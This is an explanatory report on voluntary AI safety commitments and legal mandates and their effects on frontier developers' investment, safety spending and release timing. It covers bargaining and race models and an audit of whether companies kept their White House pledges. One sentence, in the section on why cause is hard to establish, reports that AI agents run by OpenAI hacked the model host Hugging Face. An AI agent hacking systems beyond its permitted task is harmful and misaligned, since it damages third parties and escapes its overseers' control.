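# Voluntary AI safety commitments and mandated requirements: their effects on frontier developers' investment and release decisions

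## The instruments compared and what counts as a change in investment

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Training a model means running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips, often for months, which takes money, electricity and scarce engineers. Since 2023 these companies have promised governments and the public that they will test their models, guard them against theft and hold back any they cannot make safe enough. Since 2025 the European Union and several American states have also imposed legal duties on them.

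Evidence that a company kept its commitments does not show that they changed how much it spends, what it spends the money on, or when it trains and releases its models. The company may have made the same decisions without them.

### Pledges, mandates and graduated incentives

A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law obliges a developer to make or keep. The best-known example is the set of eight pledges in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Seven companies promised, among other things, to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to invest in cybersecurity. A company that broke one of these pledges would risk bad press and the government's anger, but not a fine. Such promises can still gain some legal weight over time. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary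 commitments for AI safety* that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. A pledge that most of an industry keeps can therefore become the standard for judging the rest.

A mandate is a legal duty backed by a penalty or a power to block training or release. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its large-scale risks. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

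A graduated incentive is a rule or benefit whose strength varies with a developer's size, risk or conduct. California's SB 53 grades by size. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations (arithmetic steps in training, a common measure of computing power), and it adds further duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's new AI law grades fines by conduct, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Rewards can also be graduated, such as a safe harbour that gives legal protection to a firm that meets a stated standard.

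Real rules mix these types. SB 53 is a mandate with graduated duties. The Commission starts by talking with a provider's technical staff and reserves its formal powers for when talks fall short. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice to comply with the Act. "Pledges versus mandates" is therefore shorthand for a scale, and a developer's place on it depends on the consequences of doing nothing.

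### Three outcomes, and a small budget

Frontier investment is the money, computing power and staff that a frontier developer commits. An instrument could change three things about it:

- total spending on more capable models;
- the share of money, computing power and staff that goes to safety, meaning work to reduce the harm that models could do;
- the timing of training and release.

The safety share needs a separate count for each resource, because a company could assign a tenth of its researchers to safety and give them a hundredth of its chips. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, complicates the measurement of timing. If a company delays a launch by six months while its own engineers use the model, the public waits longer, but the company's own pace may change very little.

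The outcomes can also move in opposite directions from the ones a reader would guess. Take an invented company that doubles its budget in a year and also doubles the share that goes to safety:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $10.0 billion | $20.0 billion | +100% |
| Safety spending | $0.5 billion | $2.0 billion | +300% |
| Capability spending | $9.5 billion | $18.0 billion | +89% |
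| Safety share | 5% | 10% | doubled |

The company could truthfully announce that it had quadrupled its safety spending, but it also spent $8.5 billion more on making its models more capable. Capability spending is the total budget multiplied by one minus the safety share, so when the safety share rises from 5% to 10%, capability spending falls only if the total budget grows by less than about 5.6% (0.95 divided by 0.90). The table is therefore much more reassuring to someone who thinks danger comes mainly from safety work lagging behind than to someone who thinks it comes mainly from capability itself.

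The line between safety spending and commercial spending is partly a matter of bookkeeping. The only 2023 pledge that mentions investing concerns cybersecurity for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, describe weights as the core intellectual property behind an AI system. Protecting them keeps the model away from criminals who could misuse it and from competitors who could profit from it. The cost could therefore be classified as either kind of spending, and a company would have good reason to pay it even without a pledge.

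The major pledges, made at the White House and the Seoul summit, contain no spending figures and put no ceiling on total spending. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promise "sufficient resources" and continual investment in their ability to assess and reduce risk. One of the eight White House pledges commits companies to develop and deploy advanced AI to help address society's greatest challenges, and the Seoul signatories repeated it.

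The promises are most restrictive about timing. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, which each company chooses for itself with outside input. The 2023 pledges were looser. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had promised tests without explaining how the results would affect a decision to release.

### Chronology, July 2023 to December 2026

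Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House pledges on 21 July 2023. Sixteen companies, including all seven, joined the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, and others signed later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. A safety framework is a developer's document that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic already had one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Around the Paris summit in February 2025, Wildeford counted new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and a revised one from Google DeepMind.

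The laws came next. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026 according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins. According to Skadden, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires yearly independent audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act also takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

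The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. An amending law that summer postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the power to fine model providers has applied since 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

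In the United States, by contrast, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord is a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as leaving legislation for later. On 3 December, officials and the companies set the first dates: an external auditor by the end of 2026 and a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

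Congress has passed no equivalent. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, dates from 23 July 2026. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). After Democrats won both chambers in November, the bill's Democratic co-author was reworking it to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

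By early December 2026, the EU duties had applied for sixteen months, with only four months of enforcement, and California's law had applied for eleven. New York's and Illinois' laws had not taken effect. Companies plan data centres and large training runs well ahead, so an effect on total spending could easily exist without being visible in such a short record.

### Why cause is hard to establish

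Additionality is the part of a change that would not have happened without the instrument. Suppose a new safety law took effect between the two years of the invented budget. If the company would have spent $20 billion with 10% on safety anyway, the law's additionality is zero. If it would instead have spent $22 billion with 5% on safety, safety would have received $1.1 billion and capability $20.9 billion. In that case the law raised safety spending by $0.9 billion and lowered capability spending by $2.9 billion compared with what they would have been, even though capability spending almost doubled that year. The company's accounts are identical in both cases, so calculating additionality also requires an estimate of what the company would have spent without the law.

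Researchers usually use a comparison group to estimate what a developer would have spent without a commitment or rule, but here there is hardly any such group. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed voluntary commitments in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the EU's and California's rules apply to any developer that meets their conditions. A company also trains a model once and sells it in many places, so it has no separate Illinois training budget to compare with a Texas one. Release dates are more promising, because a company can launch a model in one region and hold it back in another.

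When some firms stay out of a pledge, they may differ from those that join. If the firms that join were already doing well, the pledge can look successful without having changed their behaviour, which is called a selection effect. For example, if signatories spend 8% of their budgets on safety and other firms spend 4%, the pledge looks effective, but signatories may have been spending 8% the year before they joined. Firms leaving a pledge can also distort the comparison. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Wildeford recounts that it dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. If companies leave when a promise becomes harder to keep, those that remain will tend to be the ones that had the least difficulty keeping it.

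Accidents and new laws also coincide. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, and AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The EU's enforcement powers took effect days later. Crowell & Moring say AI-enabled breaches helped prompt the wave of state laws. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their safety practices after recent incidents. If either company reports a bigger safety budget for 2026, the accident, the new laws and the regulator's questions could all plausibly explain it.

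Companies can also make pledges in anticipation of law. Regulatory threat is the chance, as firms see it, that a mandate will follow if they do too little. The White House announced the 2023 pledges in the same document in which it promised an executive order and legislation, so companies signed knowing that a mandate might follow. Some of the apparent effect of the pledges may therefore be the effect of an expected law. The threat can also change when the law does not. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models in May 2026 because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The November elections presumably raised the threat again. Nobody outside the companies can observe how seriously their executives took either event.

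Voluntary commitments also make a law's effect harder to measure. California began requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks in 2026, when several of them had already done so. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. On that view, the law's added effect is to keep companies from weakening or abandoning their frameworks, which a before-and-after comparison would miss. Ee and O'Brien raised the possibility in 2023 that pledges might block regulation. If they do, an estimate of a pledge's effect should subtract whatever the blocked law would have achieved.

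Free riding, in which a firm gains from other firms' restraint or reputation without doing its share, distorts even a good comparison. Wildeford describes the incentive as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone is better off if all companies are careful, but a company that cuts corners while the others hold back can move faster and take their customers. Suppose a signatory cuts capability spending by $1 billion and a rival outside the pledge responds by adding $1 billion. A researcher comparing the two would find a gap of $2 billion and might call the pledge a success, although the industry's total spending has not changed.

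### What each kind of evidence can show

In formal models, economists specify what each company wants and work out how it would respond to a pledge, a fine or a rival's pause. They can show that a mandate could slow or speed up development under stated assumptions, but estimating the size of the effect in practice requires data. Audits of pledges use data, comparing what companies promised with what they have visibly done, but a company can score perfectly by doing what it would have done without the pledge.

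Company records of money, chips and staff measure the outcomes most directly, but they cover only what companies choose to disclose. Case histories of a paused training run or a late release can establish the order of events and test a company's stated reason against what else was happening at the time. Responses to AI laws are the newest kind of evidence and the most direct on mandates.

Researchers can estimate additionality with some confidence in other industries, where voluntary programmes have both members and non-members, and where spending data cover several years before and after regulations took effect. AI lacks these comparisons. Applying the results to AI assumes that a handful of secretive companies racing each other will respond much as larger and more open industries did.

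## Economic and game-theory models of pledges and mandates

Economists have modelled safety pledges in two main ways. In some models, a firm makes a pledge to dissuade a government from passing a law. In others, several developers race for a prize, and each decides how much care to take. Both use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

### Pledges made to avoid a law

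Most models of pledges under regulatory threat deal with pollution. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) examines whether deals between regulators and polluters help or harm the environment. In the model, a regulator and a firm can agree on a cut in pollution that the firm pays for. If they fail to agree, legislators may impose a cut by law. A companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), shows that a regulator and a single firm can always reach a deal that suits both. The agreed cut is generally larger when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

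Suppose an AI developer faces a safety law that would cost it $500 million and has a 40% chance of passing. If the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, it will pay up to $200 million, the law's expected cost, for a pledge that removes the threat. If an election then cuts the law's chances to 10%, removing the threat is worth only $50 million. A pledge signed before the election can then cost the developer more than it is worth, even though the risk from the developer's models hasn't changed.

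Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, write this limit as an inequality:

cost of the pledge ≤ p × (cost of the law) + (1 − p) × (cost of what the firm already does unprompted)

Here p is the probability of the law. In the example the firm does nothing unprompted, so the last term is zero.

The $200 million ceiling also depends on the pledge ending the threat completely. If the pledge only lowers the law's chances from 40% to 15%, it is worth 25% of $500 million, or $125 million. That figure rises to about $147 million if all the company's spending on the pledge would also count towards complying with the law. This weaker case is closer to the White House pledges of 2023, which left the threat of legislation in place.

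The model has no capability budget, so it does not determine whether the $200 million comes from profits, new investment or the budget for the next training run.

### When the public gains from the bargain

A developer willing to pay $200 million may offer less, and even the full amount may be a bad deal for the public. Suppose the law would prevent $1 billion of harm, and the developer adopts the cheapest safety measures first, so that cost rises with the square of the level of safety. A pledge costing 40% as much as the law then achieves about 63% of the law's safety, because 0.63 squared is about 0.4.

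| Outcome | Developer pays | Harm prevented | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law passes for certain | $500m | $1,000m | $500m |
| No pledge, 40% chance of the law | $200m on average | $400m on average | $200m on average |
| Pledge of $200m, no law | $200m | $632m | $432m |
| Pledge of $100m, no law | $100m | $447m | $347m |
| Pledge of $10m, no law | $10m | $141m | $131m |

Any pledge above about $25 million is better for society than waiting to see whether the law passes. A $10 million pledge is worse than waiting, so it only forestalls a stricter rule. Even the $200 million pledge is worse than a law that is certain to pass. Supporters and critics of the same pledge can therefore both be reasoning correctly if they disagree about the law's chances.

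If the law has only a 10% chance of passing, the break-even pledge falls to about $1.3 million. Even a very small pledge can then be an improvement, but only because the law is so unlikely to pass. A pledge's advantage over an uncertain law also depends on there being cheap measures to take first. If the law's benefits came from one $500 million security system that is useless until finished, a $200 million pledge might achieve nothing.

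Economists disagree about how often governments accept bad voluntary agreements. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, green and industry lobbyists compete to influence the legislature, and an agreement that improves welfare still always emerges. But Hansen (1997), using a family of simple models of policymaking, could not rule out agreements that raise firms' costs and also leave society worse off. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, models programmes in which government offers firms modest help and good publicity. He argues that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible, which leaves them little threat to bargain with.

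### Acting before the government does

Firms can also try to stop a campaign for a law from starting. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a game between firms and consumers, who would like stricter rules but need time and money to organise politically. Firms first choose how far to restrain themselves, and consumers then either accept that level or campaign for a law. Each voluntary improvement reduces what consumers could gain from a campaign, so firms can do just enough that campaigning isn't worth the time and money.

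If a campaign would bring the campaigners an expected gain of $30 million at a cost of $10 million, firms can prevent it by offering them improvements they value at only about $20 million. The firms then get most of the savings from avoiding the campaign, and the campaigners may be no better off than if they had gone ahead with it.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, found that a stronger regulatory threat can produce a weaker pledge. In their model, an industry chooses a level of voluntary action, an environmental group decides whether to pay for a campaign, and any resulting bill passes with a fixed probability. If the bill passes, a regulator imposes the level that is best for society.

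The table below applies their formulas to the $500 million law, assuming that a campaign costs the group a tenth of what the full law would be worth to it.

| Chance that a campaign produces the law | Safety needed to deter the campaign, as a share of the law's | Cost of that pledge | Average cost of making no pledge | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33% | $56m | $75m | Pledge |
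| 50% | 80% | $320m | $250m | No pledge |
| 90% | 89% | $395m | $450m | Pledge |

When the threat of a law is 15%, campaigners are easy to discourage, and the industry does so by voluntarily providing a third of the safety the law would require. At 50%, discouraging them would cost the industry more than risking the law, so voluntary safety falls to zero. At 90%, the law is so likely that the industry would rather provide most of the required safety voluntarily.

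The industry would also make no pledge at 40%, the figure in the earlier example. In that example, a regulator could promise to drop the law in return for a moderate pledge. Nobody can make that promise in this case, so the industry has to do enough to make a campaign unprofitable. A government that wants pledges may therefore need to be able to withdraw the threat of a law as well as make it.

Lyon and Maxwell use their result to explain why some American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. When the threat of regulation is distant, companies can remove it with little effort. By the same reasoning, AI companies' willingness to sign pledges when no law is close does not prove that they were acting solely out of concern about safety.

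In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm first chooses what action to take unprompted, then negotiates with the regulator, and faces a legislative fight only if the talks fail. The regulator chooses how much effort to put into that fight. If the firm has already acted, a law would achieve less, so the regulator puts in less effort and its threat of legislation weakens.

For the same $500 million law, suppose campaigning costs rise with the chance of success, and the regulator would choose to spend $100 million for a 40% chance if the developer had done nothing. The developer can spend $20 million on safety before the talks begin.

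| | Chance of the law if talks fail | Most the developer will pay in a deal | Society's net benefit if the regulator can only legislate | Society's net benefit if the regulator negotiates and gets the developer's highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early spending | 40% | $200m | $100m | $432m |
| $20m of early spending | 26% | $143m | $221m | $392m |

A developer's early spending on safety helps when the regulator can only legislate, because some safety remains even if the law fails. If the regulator negotiates instead, that spending helps the developer secure a less demanding agreement. For AI, this suggests that a company's unprompted safety framework could be beneficial in itself and still weaken the terms of a later agreement.

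The harm appears only under particular conditions. Fleckinger and Glachant show that a firm acts early to weaken the regulator's bargaining position only when the regulator is a strong enough bargainer, and that early action has no effect on welfare if the regulator's effort changes the strictness of the law but not its chances of passing. Few AI bills would fit either case neatly, since lobbying usually affects both strictness and the chances of passing.

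All these bargains are harder to reach when several firms benefit from removing one threat. Segerson and Miceli found that free riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that would be taxed unless it met a shared target, and found that a subset of the firms still has reason to join.

Suppose five developers face a 40% chance of a law that would cost each of them $500 million, for an expected cost of $200 million each. The government will drop the law if the industry spends $450 million on safety in total. Three developers can cover this by paying $150 million each, which is less than the expected cost of the law. If one of the three left, the other two would have to pay $225 million each, so they would stop paying and the threat of the law would return. The three therefore stay in, and the other two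 developers benefit without paying. Counting signatures would not show how much of the industry's safety spending depends on those three.

### Races between developers

The regulatory-threat models leave out the possibility that a careful company loses its market to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

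A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is higher, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

The paper solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its choice alone. Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts safety slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which has a 1/n chance. Setting the gain, s × e/μ, equal to the loss, 1/n, gives s = μ/(e × n), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. More rivals mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster by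 cutting safety.

The paper also solves the cases where teams know only their own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

These races become more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety, while a team that knows it is weak may take risks to catch up. With five teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals', halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

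Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win against more competitors. If μ is 10, for instance, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that merging teams usually helps.

Their warning is about information on rivals' capabilities. A law that makes developers publish their safety procedures reveals a different kind of information, and could even reassure a company that its competitors are being careful. Published test scores are closer to the information that is harmful in the model.

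The paper does not discuss pledges or laws, but its model can be used to compare them. With five teams that do not know any team's capability, including their own, μ at 2 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. A law that held all five to 0.8 would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20% without changing any team's chance of winning. If one team alone pledged 0.8 and kept to it while the others stayed at 0.4, its chance of winning would fall from 20% to about 7%, and the overall chance of disaster would fall only to 57%. That team would have a good reason to drop its pledge.

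### How long the race lasts

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the AI race as a series of rounds in which each developer acts safely or unsafely. Acting safely costs money and takes more time, so an unsafe developer moves s times as fast. Developers share a small benefit each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

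The model uses evolutionary game theory, so it does not assume that developers calculate perfectly. Players tend to copy whoever is doing well, and the model tracks which strategies spread through an imaginary population of developers. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others begin safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

In a short race for a large prize, two developers who both cut corners finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep their gains only with probability 1 − r, where r is the risk of disaster. They would both do better if both were safe when s × (1 − r) is less than 1, which happens when r is above 1 − 1/s. But a developer who cuts corners against a safe rival takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only when r is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s).

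If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds for the risk of disaster are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, disaster is so likely that developers choose safety without any rule. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off acting safely but end up acting unsafely. Below 33%, speed is better in the model for the group as well as for each developer. A safety rule is therefore useful only in the middle range, and Han and colleagues warn that it can reduce welfare when the risk is below 33%.

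In the model, copying a rival's conduct does not keep developers safe in a short race, because by the time a safe developer retaliates, the unsafe one is already ahead and close to the prize. In a long race, the benefits earned along the way matter more than the final prize, and the safe and copying strategies spread. Under some conditions, developers in a long race are too cautious for their own good.

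### A two-developer race with and without a penalty

Later papers by the same group illustrate the dilemma with simpler payoffs. The prize is worth 10,000, or 100 per round for a safe developer, who needs 100 rounds to reach it. Each round also brings 4 in shared income. Safety costs 1 per round, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast. This example assumes a 60% risk of disaster.

Two safe developers each receive half the prize and half the income, minus the cost of safety, or 50 + 2 − 1 = 51 per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one would receive 150 from the prize, because it finishes sooner, plus 2.4 in income. It keeps these only 40% of the time, so its average payoff is 61. Two unsafe developers average 40% of (75 + 2), or 31 each. In the tables, the first number in each cell is A's average payoff per round and the second is B's.

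| No penalty | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 51, 51 | 1, 61 |
| A is unsafe | 61, 1 | 31, 31 |

Developers A and B each do better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 31 when they could have had 51 if both were safe. A promise to be safe doesn't change these payoffs, so without enforcement both developers would break it.

Suppose both developers have signed a pledge, and an outside body cuts the speed of anyone who breaks it from 1.5 to 0.5. The violator then falls behind a safe rival and loses the prize.

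| Penalty for breaking the pledge | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 51, 51 | 102, 1 |
| A is unsafe | 1, 102 | 11, 11 |

Safety is now the better choice whatever the other developer does. For simplicity, the table applies the slowdown from the start, whereas the models apply it after the first violation.

A large enough fine can achieve the same result. A developer gains an extra 10 by breaking the pledge when its rival is safe, so a fine of more than 10 that is certain to be imposed is enough when each developer trusts the other to be safe. If A expects B to cheat, however, A gets 31 by cheating and 1 by being safe, so the fine must exceed 30. With a fine of 20, both could end up safe or both unsafe, depending on what each expects of the other.

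### Punishments, rewards and the danger of over-regulation

Competitors can impose penalties as well as governments. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can slow down unsafe ones, though doing so also slows their own progress. They might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate. If the punishment is strong enough to halt both sides and the prize is large, safe developers that punish prevail throughout the range where developers need an incentive to act safely.

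However, the same punishment also makes developers choose safety when, in the model, both would do better by moving fast. If the risk of disaster in the example falls from 60% to 10%, two unsafe developers each receive 90% of 77, or 69, compared with 51 for two safe ones. If the slowdown applies to every unsafe developer, each still chooses safety, because an unsafe one would lose to a safe rival. Both then finish with 51, which is 18 less than two unsafe developers would each receive without the punishment. The paper calls this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only when the risk is high, but it would need to know the risk and the speed advantage early in a technology's life, when there is little data on either.

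The 2020 paper also considers rewards, in which a safe developer helps another safe developer move faster, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge, but again slows itself somewhat. In several of the paper's scenarios, rewards increased speed while keeping developers safe, and did not cause over-regulation. Such rewards would not suit a government that wants AI capability to advance more slowly.

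Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting developers decide whether they can be punished for acting unsafely. Before the race, two developers can agree to act safely. If both agree and one breaks the agreement, the other developer or an outside institution punishes it. A developer that refuses to agree can act unsafely without punishment.

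Developers have a reason to sign because, under the model's main signing strategies, signatories promise safety only to each other and act unsafely against those who refuse. At a 60% risk, a developer that stays out faces an unsafe rival and gets a payoff of 31, while two signatories get 51 each. At a 10% risk, two developers who stay out get 69 each, while two signatories still get 51. Developers therefore sign when the risk is high and stay out when it is low, without the regulator needing to know which case applies.

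The paper tests this with five strategies:

- signing and acting safely, without punishing cheats;
- signing, acting safely and punishing cheats;
- signing and cheating;
- refusing to sign but acting safely anyway;
- refusing to sign and acting unsafely.

At low risk, developers that refuse to sign and act unsafely dominate. At intermediate risk, those that sign and punish cheats take over. At high risk, safety is attractive enough that developers choose it without signing. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. The results are similar when an institution punishes cheats instead, except that developers no longer have a punishing strategy.

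Developers can choose whether to join the commitments that the paper calls voluntary, but once they sign, they face a penalty for breaking them, much as they would under a mandate. The paper suggests enforcing the commitments through legal contracts and names the European Union and the United Nations as possible outside enforcers. The result therefore supports opt-in rules with enforcement, but offers little support for the White House or Seoul pledges, which any signatory could break without a fine.

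Real AI laws do not fully match the proposal either. A company that declines to sign the EU's code of practice must still obey the AI Act, whereas a developer in the model that refuses to sign faces no restrictions. Real pledges also lack the condition that makes signing attractive in the model, since a company's safety promise usually applies whether or not the competitors it faces have made the same promise.

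### How much depends on the assumptions

The race models rely heavily on the assumption of a single winner, but several frontier developers currently sell competing models. If the two developers in the example instead share the market of 100 per round according to their speed, the dilemma disappears at a 60% risk of disaster, because an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 25, while staying safe would have brought it 51.

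If developers share the market, both still cut corners to their joint loss when the risk of disaster is between about 2% and 18%. Below 2%, they gain slightly from both being unsafe. Competition in an ordinary market can produce the same problem as a winner-takes-all race, but at lower risks of disaster. Which version is more realistic depends on whether one company could gain a permanent lead, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

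The penalties also depend on someone being able to see which developers are unsafe. If a regulator catches only one violation in five, the fine needed to remove a gain of 10 rises from 10 to 50. Outsiders may catch fewer than that, because much of AI development happens inside companies.

Even good detection fails if the penalty doesn't affect what the developer is racing for. In *To regulate or not*, a developer caught acting unsafely loses its income for that round but keeps its chance at the prize. In one short-race example, a 50% chance of being caught each round left the thresholds of 33% and 78% unchanged. In a long race, detection does discourage unsafe behaviour because the income from each round matters more.

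The same reasoning applies to fines under AI laws. Breaking the pledge in the example raises a developer's payoff by about a fifth, from 51 to 61, while the EU's maximum fine is 3% of one year's worldwide turnover. The comparison is rough because the example's numbers are illustrative, but a company that expected to win a large and lasting lead might reasonably treat such a fine as a cost of doing business. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is closer to the slowdown in the race models, because the Commission can use it to take away the lead.

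Nobody knows how much safety slows developers down, or how much it costs them, as precisely as the models require. In the short-race model, if cutting corners makes a developer 10% faster, a safety rule helps when the risk of disaster is between 9% and 70%, which includes a risk of 50%. If cutting corners makes the developer three times as fast, the range shifts to between 67% and 89%, and the same rule counts as over-regulation at a 50% risk. In the bargaining example, if a law might cost the developer anywhere from $300 million to $1 billion, the most it would pledge to avoid the law is somewhere between $120 million and $400 million. A government offered $100 million could not tell whether that was nearly all the company would pay or only a quarter of it. The company knows more about its costs than the government does and has a reason to exaggerate them.

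The imitation models also assume that developers can learn from one another's experience. In the main examples, 100 developers copy successful strategies over many races. A handful of companies running one race could not learn that way, particularly if the first serious accident was severe enough to prevent any later races.

The finding about over-regulation has another weakness, which matters more for AI than for most products. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. In the simple version, an unsafe developer loses its gains if a disaster occurs, and they report that their 2019 results also hold when the developers share the losses. But the payoffs in the example exclude harm to users, bystanders and other outsiders. At a 10% risk of disaster, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, but society would be worse off with the unsafe pair if an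 accident's harm to outsiders were a few times the value of the prize. Blanket penalties that look excessive in the model could then be justified, and developers that chose to stay out of a pledge would be exposing other people to the risk.

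## Audits of whether developers keep their pledges

A penalty for breaking a safety agreement works only if someone can tell who has broken it. Academics and nonprofit groups have tried to assess how much outsiders can tell about whether AI companies keep their pledges. They compare each company's promises with its published documents and score the result. None of them can inspect a company's computers, accounts or internal records, so the scores depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

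### The White House pledges of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most detailed audit. It covers 16 companies: the seven that made the pledges in July 2023, the eight that joined that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The eight pledges are too vague to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the pledges' wording. The promise on societal risks, for instance, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point only if it had published sufficient evidence itself by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed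 on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 53.3% in conference proceedings, although the paper's abstract gives 52% in one version and 54% in another. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple came last with 13%. Microsoft's score is 83% in one version and 73% in another, so small differences between companies mean little.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September 2023 signatories 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish their evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the July group's business better. Inflection's score supports this explanation, because it signed in July but scored only 37%. The other six July signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. They took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with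 41% for the ten companies outside the forum. The kind of company therefore seems to matter more than the date it signed, which is consistent with a selection effect.

The audit also has no baseline from before the pledges, so the 24-point gap between the two groups could have existed before anyone signed. Its automated search covered evidence from the start of 2023 onward, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing six months before it signed.

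A company could have kept its pledges and still scored low, because only one of the eight, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful than the leading ones at the time, such as GPT-4, whereas the audit scored each company's main model at the end of 2024.

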